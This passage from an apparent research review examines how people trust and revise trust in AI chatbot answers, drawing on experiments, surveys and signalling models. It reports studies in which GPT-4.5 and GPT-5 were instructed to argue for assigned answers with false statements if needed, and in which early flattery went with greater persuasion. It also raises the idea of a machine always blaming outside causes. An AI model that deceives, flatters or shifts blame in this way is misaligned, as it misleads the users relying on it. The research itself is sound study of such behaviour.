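| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The payments make it possible to estimate roughly how much participants believed the answers they gave when relying on AI. A right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten, so participants could expect to gain by answering only if they thought they had a better than 50% chance of being right. Those with access to AI answered at least 92% of the questions even when paid, so if they cared about the money, they thought nearly all their answers were more likely right than wrong. Confidence ratings were consistent with this, averaging 74 out of 100 with AI and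 38 without it when participants were paid for accuracy, and 76 and 30 when they were not. But ten cents is a small sum, and some people may have copied the AI's answer just to get through the questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments confirmed this. Payment made people ask for advice less often, and people with access to AI gave more right answers when paid. Evidently, they could resist the advice to some extent when they had a reason to.

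Following the advice may have been sensible delegation to a tool that participants had reason to think reliable, though the researchers argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and somebody whose chatbot usually gets films right has some reason to believe it about a turtle. Still, default trust should be low for obscure details, and the participants gave up real knowledge. Without payment, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. The same trust would have caused fewer errors with the best current models, which were often right on all but the hardest question.

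Outside the laboratory, the usual sign of reliance is whether people follow links to the sources. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that in March 2025 Google users clicked on links to other websites less often when they saw an AI summary. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* reports rates of 8% with a summary and 15% without. Some of the difference may arise because Google shows summaries for questions that need less reading anyway.

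The Reuters Institute's 4% figure for clicking through from chatbots, mentioned earlier, is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 9% of the sample used chatbots for news, so nearly half of those users say they regularly click through. They were also more likely than search engine users to say they clicked to verify something.

People who click on the links in AI search answers don't necessarily doubt the answers. In the six-country survey, 46% of people who trusted the answers said they often or always clicked on the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to read more, or may trust the answers because they have seen them match the sources.

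### Comparison with belief in people

People are also bad at telling whether others are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from true statements without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 61% of the truths to be honest, but also 53% of the lies. By the odds rule, someone's judgement that a statement is honest should multiply the odds that it is honest by only about 1.15.

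Truth bias is the tendency to judge more statements honest than the evidence warrants, and Levine regards it as a result of the truth-default. Participants in the film experiments trusted an adviser without knowing that it was usually wrong. Their mistake resembles that of a person who is used to honest answers and has just met a liar, although the AI model's errors came from ignorance rather than an intention to deceive.

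This evidence doesn't show that people believe AI more than they believe other people. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards somebody else's advice, and they find their participants' deference striking by comparison. But none of their participants got the same wrong answers from a human adviser, and many had no answer of their own to move away from. A proper comparison would give everyone the same advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

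In most labelling experiments, people rate text lower when they think it comes from AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read identically worded medical advice attributed to a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor using AI. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that an AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

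In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Experts in the subject gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made their estimates less accurate.

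Later work suggests that neither preference is general. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, could make people prefer either the human or the algorithm by changing how they described each one's expertise. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, asked people to count the individuals in photographs of crowds. Participants relied more on an algorithm's advice when the crowds were larger. So a person who rates medical advice lower because it comes from an AI might still accept a chatbot's answer to a question she finds difficult. The label experiments also ask mainly for ratings, and participants can express suspicion in a rating without any consequences for themselves.

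Children are a useful comparison because they have had less time to pick up adult opinions about machines. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann, Goldman and colleagues had preschoolers watch a robot name familiar objects correctly and a human name them wrongly. Five-year-olds then preferred the robot's names for new objects, while three-year-olds had no clear preference. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, found that children aged three to six also favoured the more accurate informant but leaned towards the robot when both had been accurate. Young children evidently don't need their informant to be human. But small children find robots exciting, and these robots had bodies and faces, so the results may not carry over to text on a screen.

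### What sets the starting level

The experiments with length and confidence signs found that the wording of an answer affects how far people believe it. The brand also affects belief. In the six-country survey, 12% of people trusted Microsoft's Copilot and the same share trusted Meta AI, but about 7% distrusted Copilot and about 16% distrusted Meta AI. Most people can't compare the two systems' accuracy, so the difference may well reflect their feelings about the companies.

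The user's ignorance matters at least as much, because she knows little that a false answer could contradict. In the exam experiments, participants scored 51% with GPT-3.5's help, while GPT-3.5 scored 52% alone, so they had almost nothing to add. An early fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found that people who checked claims with help from a language model or retrieved passages were on average over 60% confident even in their wrong verdicts. People without help were less confident.

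Whether people use a chatbot at all depends partly on the topic. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. By October, only 8% were using them for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Caution about politics may explain part of this, but many people don't look for election information or already get it elsewhere.

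Experience with older tools probably also raises users' initial trust in AI. More Americans read AI summaries in search results (60%) than use chatbots (49%), so many people see AI answers on a page they have relied on for years. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they trusted such answers, they often mentioned speed and the vast amount of information behind them, which are also reasons for trusting a search engine. But unlike a chatbot, which usually gives one answer, a list of search results may show that sources disagree.

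Calculators may encourage the same habit, since people learn at school that a machine's arithmetic needs no checking. In the screenshot experiment, participants rated the mathematical answers as highly as the gardening ones, although the wrong mathematical answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Anyone who remembered the formula could have caught the mistake in the 30 seconds they were required to spend on the screenshot. None of these studies measured how much trust people carry over from calculators or search engines, so the size of that effect is unknown.

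## How users revise their trust after true and false answers

Someone who learns that a chatbot gave them a false answer may have no way to punish anybody for it, but they can believe the chatbot less next time. Experiments suggest that people apply this mild sanction when someone shows them the errors, and that without such help they may keep following a system that is always wrong.

### Five conversations with one adviser

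Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on this question. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer. Then they discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor" in a chat window, and could change their answers afterwards. The instructions warned them that the advisor might be wrong, but didn't mention that it was an AI system.

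The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. For each conversation, the researchers assigned it one of the two answers and instructed it to persuade the student as effectively as possible, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued against the student's original answer, whether that was right or wrong, and the researchers counted how many students came to agree with it.

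Among students whose adviser had been right every time, 95% adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. The figure was 80% when the adviser had been right half the time and 61% when it had never been right. Each group had only about 40 students. The gap between 95% and 61% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 80% figure doesn't differ reliably from either of the others.

Students trusted an adviser somewhat less after seeing it give wrong answers, though most still followed it. The fifth question was always one they had been very unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The drop in trust was clearer on the earlier questions, where students felt confident. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

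Whether 61% is too many depends on what the students expected beforehand. Suppose a student's past experience of such advice is equivalent to having seen ten answers, nine of them right. After four errors, that becomes nine right out of 14, or 64%. If she is about 60% sure of her own answer to the fifth question, as these students were, she should still follow the adviser. But if her experience is equivalent to only two answers, at the same 90%, four errors lower her estimate to 30%, and on a two-choice question she should pick the answer the adviser didn't recommend.

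By the same arithmetic, someone who has had hundreds of good answers from a chatbot should barely react to one bad answer, but should react to four in a row. If errors were independent, an adviser that is right 90% of the time would get four answers in a row wrong only once in 10,000 attempts, so a student who sees this happen should suspect something unusual.

A good record can also lead users to accept false answers. When the adviser that had always been right argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, 96% of students accepted it.

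### Errors that nobody points out

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students, who never learned the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on whether students adopted its answer. The rate was 90% for the adviser that had always been right, 88% for the one that had been right half the time and 89% for the one that had always been wrong.

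Because these two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 students, randomly assigning them to receive the correct answers or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing as the fifth question the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and by having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. Half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that gave an answer without a reason.

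| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Third: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

The percentages are the shares of students who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that students preferred the always-wrong adviser. But nearly half of the students who had talked with that adviser gave up a correct answer, even though their average confidence in it had been 95%.

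The students also learned from the correct answers that two of their own first four answers, all given with high confidence, were wrong. They had seen the adviser get all four right, so the 67% who gave up their own fifth answer had a fair reason to do so, even though they were misled.

Students in the groups without feedback noticed some errors. In the third experiment, they adopted the adviser's answer in 81% of the early disagreements when it was true and in 48% when it was false. Yet resisting one false answer didn't make them more sceptical later. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user can catch a chatbot in several mistakes and still trust each new answer as much as if it had made none.

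People have done better with other kinds of advice. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the dates of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the correct dates. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can see that an adviser who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 doesn't know the answer. A wrong answer to a two-choice question can't be absurdly far off in this way. An adviser who can explain himself at length may also make a poor guess look reasonable.

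The questions were unusually favourable to the adviser because the researchers chose ones that people find hard. Students got about 49% right, no better than guessing. The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university who were not paid for accuracy. The model was also arguing for assigned answers, many of which it would not have given if asked neutrally. Real chatbots make mistakes less often, but people mostly ask them about things they don't know, so they are often no better able to notice errors than these students were.

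Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade. The model was more successful at persuading people when it flattered them early on, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

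Outside the laboratory, people often learn late or never whether an answer was true. A person who follows a diet recommended by a chatbot may not know for months whether it worked, and even then she can't easily separate its effects from those of everything else she did. Errors that nobody detects don't damage the source's credibility, and they also weaken the threat of any heavier penalty.

### Human and AI advisers

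For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and paired some of them with GPT-5 and others with another participant. Both kinds of adviser argued for answers that the researchers had assigned. All 263 decision-makers learned the correct answer after each conversation. Their final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, when the adviser had no track record yet, decision-makers adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

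This does not by itself show that people trust AI more than they trust other people, because the researchers told participants only that they would talk to "an advisor". Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI system, while those who had talked to a person were about evenly split on whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Participants in the human group followed the adviser about equally often whether they thought they were talking to a person (51%) or a machine (47%). That comparison comes closer to measuring trust in AI as such, and participants showed no clear preference.

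GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. When arguing for a correct answer, GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the human advisers. One human adviser claimed that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". The difference between 83% and 65% is therefore probably due more to how persuasive the messages were than to any belief about who wrote them.

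An adviser's record also mattered more when the adviser was an AI. In the final conversation, 90% of participants followed an AI adviser that had been right every time, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference. Participants may expect a machine to keep performing as it has. Or the accurate human advisers may have gained little credit because they explained the right answers so badly. The second explanation fits the ratings, since participants noticed how often the human advisers had been wrong but didn't rate the accurate ones as more reliable.

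Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". Their planned comparison found no significant rise in trust even when the AI adviser was always right. They later made a fairer comparison, matching conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, and found that trust rose from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore increase trust somewhat, but most of the trust was there at the start.

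Psychologists used to worry more that people would trust algorithms too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make errors become unwilling to use it, even if it does better than the human alternative. The later experiments by Logg, Hou, Bogert and their co-authors found no general preference for human advice. The fourth experiment also tested how participants responded to errors they saw for themselves. Errors lowered reliance on the AI more than reliance on people, as algorithm aversion would predict. But when advisers were right only half the time, participants were still at least as willing to follow the AI (55%) as the human (45%).

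### Mistaken or instructed to mislead

A hearer who catches a false statement still has to work out why the speaker made it. If he was ignorant, she should trust him less on that subject. If he meant to mislead her, she should trust him less on every subject where he might have the same motive.

At the end of the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements came from errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that had always been wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 out of 7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions. Students rated this adviser as unreliable but could not tell why it was. The adviser, GPT-4.5, could answer the questions correctly and argued for false answers because it was instructed to.

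The students probably couldn't tell whether a false answer was a mistake or a result of the model's instructions. Levine found that checking facts and motives helps people detect lies. Feedback gave the students the facts, but a chat window doesn't show what instructions a company or researcher has given a model. A shopping assistant that recommends an overpriced kettle may have poor information, or it may have been instructed to favor the shop. A customer who assumes it made a mistake will go on trusting it about other products.

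### Estimates of an AI's accuracy

Jones and colleagues measured what people did with an answer that came with an argument. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured how much a recommendation without an argument changed people's credence. A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the messages a person receives, and people usually know little about the one behind an AI system's advice.

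In each of 160 rounds, 377 Americans estimated the probability that the person in a photograph of a face was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". Participants could revise their estimate before moving straight on to the next photograph, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus. Half knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The researchers told the other half that it was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them with each recommendation how often it was right for people over 21 and for people under 21.

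Participants judged 62% of the photographs correctly on their own and 66% after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI was right on 76%, so nearly all of them would have done better by always following it. They left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases, and 32 participants never changed one. Keeping an estimate was often reasonable, because the AI's recommendation matched an answer they were already sure of.

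By the rough standard of Bayes' rule, participants revised their estimates too little when they were unsure and too much when the AI contradicted something they were sure of. The AI answered "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by about 2.75. A participant who started at 45% should therefore have gone up to about 69%, but those who started between 40% and 50% went up by only about eight points. Those who had been almost certain that the person was under 21 started at an average of 2.5% and should have gone up to about 7%, but they went up to 32%.

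This calculation assumes that the AI's errors were independent of the participant's, but both may well misjudge a face that looks old for its age. Participants who claimed near-certainty may also have been less certain than they said, in which case a large revision could have been sensible.

After the last round, participants estimated the AI's accuracy.

| | Actual accuracy | Estimate by those given accuracy figures | Estimate by those given none |
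|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 76% | 68% | 67% |
| When it said "over 21" | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| When it said "under 21" | 80% | 62% | 58% |

Both groups underestimated the AI's accuracy. The accuracy figures brought people's estimates somewhat closer to the truth, but the two groups revised their beliefs about the photographs in almost the same way. This suggests that publishing test scores may not lead users to trust AI systems by the right amount. A person may roughly remember reading that a chatbot is right 76% of the time and still treat its answers just as she would have without that number.

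Kovach and colleagues also checked whether participants relied less on the AI after it seemed to have made a mistake, for instance when it contradicted someone who was nearly certain and hardly changed her mind. The next recommendation influenced these participants slightly less, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. As in the experiments without feedback, people rejected particular advice without lowering their opinion of the adviser.

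When people see whether an AI system's answer was right, they revise their opinion of the system in the correct direction but not far enough. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 experiment with repeated feedback, participants' estimates of an AI's accuracy moved about half as far as Bayes' rule required. For example, if an error should lower a user's estimate from 90% to 82%, she would lower it to about 86%. A user who starts out trusting a poor system too much will therefore need to see more bad answers than she should before she realizes how poor it is.

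Participants underused the AI in the photograph experiment and followed it too readily in most of the conversations. One likely reason is that the photograph recommendations came without an argument. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of students gave up a confident, correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line hint. People also have a lifetime of practice at judging ages from faces and much less at working out whether a shrunken Earth would be smooth.

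### The price of confident mistakes

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that a mistake damages a human witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. The British Psychological Society describes one of their experiments, in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. After people learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

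People seem to be judging the speaker's calibration. Someone who was unsure and wrong has at least shown that her doubts can be well founded. In a later pair of experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people chose which of two opposing witnesses to believe based on whether each had been justified in believing what she said. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. On that view, a pharmacist who confidently gave a wrong answer because the manufacturer had misprinted the leaflet should lose less credibility than one who had guessed.

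Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, explain why a speaker should lose more for being wrong when she was confident. A confident speaker commits herself to her message and accepts a greater loss, to her reputation or otherwise, if it proves unreliable. Her willingness to risk that loss gives hearers a reason to believe her. Confidence is then informative because faking it is risky, provided that hearers discover the errors and penalize the speaker for them.

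A chatbot can answer confidently whether or not anyone would face consequences for a mistake. Users could still lower their trust more after a confident error than after a hedged one, but only if the chatbot hedges often enough for them to notice the difference. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study almost never declined to answer. Jones and colleagues instructed the persuasive models in their experiments to defend an assigned answer, so the models' confidence did not indicate whether the answer was true.

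Judging calibration is also harder than counting errors, because the hearer has to remember both how sure a speaker was and whether she was right. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports experiments in which five- and six-year-olds considered an informant's confidence and her accuracy, but only adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Adults can't make this judgment about a chatbot if they never learn which of its answers were wrong.

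The drop in trust after wrong answers in Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment was a sanction, but it doesn't show that a confident chatbot loses more trust than a hesitant one. Tenney and colleagues compared witnesses who made the same errors with different levels of confidence, but none of these experiments made that comparison with chatbots.

### Apologies and corrections

A person who has given a false answer can try to repair the damage by apologising. Chatbots produce apologies readily, even when they have done nothing wrong. When one user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost him $130, it replied that it was "really sorry", then asked what the topic had been. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use this and similar exchanges in *Chatbot apologies* to ask whether such replies can be apologies.

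There is little direct evidence that apologising restores trust. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) described a chatbot's mistake to participants and let them compare three apologies: a stock phrase, an expression of sympathy and an explanation of what had gone wrong. Most preferred the explanation, though their choices varied with the mistake and the person. Some found the responses too long. Because every version contained an apology, the experiment can't show that apologising is better than simply correcting the mistake. Someone could also like an apology without believing the chatbot's next answer.

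There is stronger evidence that correcting the error helps preserve trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew gave users false information, which was then corrected by a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself. All three corrected users' beliefs about equally well, but Drew kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. Users saw the admission as a sign of honesty and attributed the error to incomplete information, although some never fully regained their original level of trust.

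Their generosity is understandable, because people who volunteer their mistakes usually care about being accurate. But a program can produce a correction without caring about accuracy, and Drew was correcting only one error. A chatbot that had to correct itself in every other answer would be unreliable, even if it was candid about its mistakes.

Research on human–robot interaction reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) suggests that apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity after repeated failures. A broken promise lowers trust more sharply than a failure that follows a simpler attempt at repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of these strategies returned trust to its earlier level, though the robot kept making mistakes and people may not have had enough time to regain trust.

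Studies disagree about what a robot should say to restore trust. In some, accepting blame worked better than denying it, and denial could be worse than saying nothing. Bai and Chen found that blaming outside circumstances worked best and admitting a lack of integrity worked worst. Whether a statement restores trust is a separate question from whether it should, since a designer who cared only about keeping users' trust might conclude that the machine should always blame something else, whether or not that was true.

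Magnus and his co-authors think that current chatbots can offer at most a "rote apology", like the recorded apology for the delay that a caller hears while on hold with her bank. They contrast it with the weightiest kind of apology described by the philosopher Nick Smith, in which the speaker accepts responsibility, feels regret and commits to not repeating the wrong. Smith treats this as an ideal, so an apology can fall well short of it and still have some value. Magnus and his co-authors therefore need further arguments to show that a chatbot cannot sincerely apologise at all.

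One argument is that apologising does more than state a fact and requires a speaker who has the standing to accept blame and has attitudes about herself. On this view, a program doesn't acquire either by repeating other people's first-person sentences. Google's Gemini once attributed a story about a male surgeon to "a subconscious bias on my part", but such a sentence reflects how people talk about themselves, not anything Gemini has observed in itself.

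Magnus and his co-authors accept, for the sake of argument, that pretence can make sense of a chatbot's factual statements, because a user who treats them as assertions may learn something about the world. People similarly use Orion's belt to find a star, although no hunter is in the sky. A defender might reply that users can also treat a chatbot's words as an apology without believing that they are one, but pretending that a chatbot is sorry only adds to a fiction about the chatbot.

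Their other argument starts from the purpose of an apology, which is to repair a relationship between people who can hold each other to account. The injured person accepts it partly because she expects the speaker to change. Many chatbots remember nothing after a conversation ends, so even if one later gives better answers, it isn't acting on a decision it expressed in the apology. This argument is weaker for systems that remember earlier conversations, and Magnus and colleagues allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. They still doubt that it could share a commitment to the moral principle it had broken.

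A user can decide how much to trust a chatbot without settling whether it can be sorry. If it apologises whenever somebody complains, it will apologise for right answers as well as wrong ones, so by the odds rule the apology should leave her credence unchanged. If it apologised only after real errors, she would at least know which answers to discard. To justify more trust in future answers, the apologies would also have to go with fewer errors, and she could learn that only from a change in the system's record. Suppose the chatbot told the woman in the pharmacy that it was sorry and linked to the leaflet that lists the dangerous combination. She would have good reason to believe the correction because of the leaflet, but the apology would not justify believing the next answer.

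## When penalties keep a speaker honest

A chatbot can produce an apology with no effort, and most human statements take almost none. Economists call communication "cheap talk" when messages are free to send and do not bind the sender. Such messages can still carry information when the speaker and the hearer want roughly the same thing, even though a liar can send them as easily as an honest person. The man in the pharmacy queue has nothing to gain from misleading the woman, so he has no reason to give her an answer he thinks is false.

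### What free messages can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a hearer whose interests only partly agree. The speaker knows a number and sends a message about it, and the hearer then chooses an action that affects them both. Suppose a physiotherapist knows how many hours of treatment a patient needs, and that any amount from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The patient wants exactly the right amount, but the therapist charges by the hour and wants him to take one hour more. Each of them suffers a loss in proportion to the square of the difference between the hours taken and the hours they wanted.

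If the patient believed exact figures, the therapist would add an hour to all of them. He would learn to subtract an hour, she would add more to make up for it, and he would soon learn nothing from the figures. A vaguer message can still inform him. Suppose she says "a little" when he needs less than 3 hours and "a lot" when he needs more. He then takes 1.5 hours or 6.5 hours, the averages of the two ranges. If he needs 2 hours, she would like him to take 3, but she truthfully says "a little" because 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is. The dividing line falls at 3 because a therapist whose patient needs exactly 3 hours wants him to take 4, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5.

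More generally, if she wants b extra hours, the line falls at 5 − 2b. (This is a special case of an equation in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course.) If she wants only half an extra hour, she can credibly use three messages, with lines at about 1.3 and 4.7 hours. Once she wants 2.5 extra hours, the line reaches zero and the patient can learn nothing from her.

Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium of their model divides the possibilities into ranges like these. In an equilibrium, neither party can do better by changing only their own strategy. Under further assumptions, the hearer does better as the parties' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. They may not, because there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the facts and the hearer ignores them. In the laboratory, *An experimental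 study of strategic information transmission* found that messages tended to become less informative as preferences diverged.

A speaker can also be believable on one question but not on another. A shopkeeper who wants to sell one of two kettles, and doesn't care which, has no reason to lie about which is better, but she has good reason to lie about whether either is any good. In a similar example from Wolitzky, an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, so both sides gain. He doubts that this result is robust, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one product might answer according to that preference.

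*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end, hearers can verify every statement, so speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie. Most speakers are somewhere in between, because they can lie but may be penalized for it.

### The price of a single lie

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, imagine a dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. If he says it gets 30 and the buyer later finds out, she may sue him, hit him or tell everyone she knows.

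Let g be what the dealer gains from the lie, q the probability that someone finds it out and traces it to him, and S the cost of the sanction to him. On average, the lie brings him g − qS more than the truth would. It is therefore not worth telling when

g ≤ qS

If the lie adds $500 to the price and q is 0.25, the sanction has to cost him at least $2,000. This assumes that he keeps the $500 even if the buyer catches him, and that he cares only about the average result. If he also has to return the money when caught, he gains g only when he gets away with the lie, so the condition becomes (1 − q)g ≤ qS and a sanction of $1,500 is enough.

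Lachmann and colleagues add that nobody would punish the dealer for saying the car gets 10 miles per gallon, although that is just as false. Hearers punish the falsehoods that hurt them, so the threat of a sanction doesn't reliably keep speakers accurate on points hearers don't care about.

### The price of losing future trust

When the only sanction is lost trust, S is what the speaker would have earned from it. Suppose the dealer earns v each month while customers believe him and nothing once they have caught him lying. Let δ be the weight he gives to next month's income compared with this month's. It is less than 1 because he is impatient and because he may leave the trade. His future income is then worth

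δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

A lie puts all of this at risk with probability q. Putting it in place of S gives the condition for staying honest:

g ≤ qδv/(1 − δ)

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, his future income is worth 9. If q is 0.5, he will resist any gain from lying up to 4.5, or four and a half months' income. If q is 0.02, the limit is 0.18, which is less than a week's income. The limit is the same for a dealer who plans to lie every month, because each lie brings both the gain and the risk.

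The formula assumes that customers find out quickly and never forgive him. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, again with v = 1.

| What the dealer loses if caught | Largest gain deterred at q = 0.5 | At q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| All income from next month on | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| Five months' income, after which customers trust him again | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| All income, but only from the tenth month after the lie | 1.7 | 0.07 |
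| All income from next month on, when δ is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Slow discovery and short memories each more than halve the deterrent, but a low chance of detection (q) weakens it far more. People who never learned the right answers hardly lowered their trust in a bad adviser, so q may be very low for many kinds of advice.

Gossip, by contrast, raises the limit tenfold if ten customers each bring in v and all hear about one lie. But v has to depend on customers believing the dealer. If he has the only cars in town, they may know that he lies and buy from him anyway.

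### Hearers who have to pay for checking

Both conditions assume a fixed q, but q depends partly on how often hearers check. Bruner (2024), in *Assertions*, models the decision to check using two friends, Alf and Betty. Alf wants Betty to put her inheritance into his bakery. He knows whether the market is good and wants the money either way, but she wants to invest only if it is good. She can take his word or investigate, which lowers her payoff. If she catches him lying, she punishes him, which lowers her payoff further, and he loses credibility.

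Betty would waste money by checking if Alf always told the truth, but he would lie if she never checked. In the only equilibrium, he sometimes lies and she sometimes checks. Suppose the market is good half the time, checking costs Betty 0.2 of what a right decision is worth to her, and punishing Alf costs her 0.4. In equilibrium, Alf says the market is good in two-thirds of the cases where it is bad. When he says it is good, Betty's credence that it is should rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. If checking cost her 0.05 instead, he would lie in only one-sixth of those cases, and her credence should rise to about 0.86.

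In this model, harsher punishment doesn't change how often Alf lies, because Betty checks less often. She checks with probability 1/(1 + s), where s is his loss of credibility divided by his gain from deceiving her. If s rises from 1 to 9, she checks one time in ten instead of one time in two.

Bruner concludes that when punishment is used to deter lying, assertions are often still weak evidence of what the speaker believes. The model favors this conclusion because Betty can discover a lie only by investigating before she invests. A real investor would notice when the bakery failed, just as the car buyer learns the true mileage by driving. If ordinary use exposes lies often enough, the simple condition g ≤ qS can hold even when nobody investigates. Bruner's argument therefore applies best to claims that are tested only when someone makes an effort to check them. He allows that a monitor who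 checked regardless of the cost would end the lying, but he thinks communities can rarely rely on one.

### Handicaps and deterrents

Bruner was replying to a dispute about why hearers can rely on assertions. The philosopher Mitchell Green argued in 2009 that assertions work like handicaps, a type of signal that biologists use to explain the peacock's tail. A large tail burdens a weak peacock more than a strong one, so peahens can take it as a sign of quality. Green thought that a speaker takes on a comparable burden, because she risks losing credibility if she breaks the norms of assertion, for instance by asserting what she doesn't believe.

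Peter Graham replied that these norms are deterrents rather than handicaps. A peacock bears the handicap of his tail even when it advertises him truthfully, whereas an honest speaker loses no credibility. A handicap also displays a quality by wasting it, as when someone shows wealth by buying a useless truck, but nobody shows credibility by wasting it. On Graham's account, a deterrent requires that hearers can find out whether a signal was honest and can punish a dishonest speaker enough to outweigh the gain. In *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, Graham (2019) adds that speakers benefit by influencing what hearers believe, and that hearers who do not benefit will stop believing them.

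Lachmann and colleagues had already shown that honest signals need not harm the signaller, even when interests conflict. In their simplest model, a signaller suffers no harm for claiming any quality up to its true one but dies if it claims more. Every signaller then advertises its true quality unharmed. The penalty for departing from the truth keeps signals honest, although nobody incurs it as long as everyone is honest.

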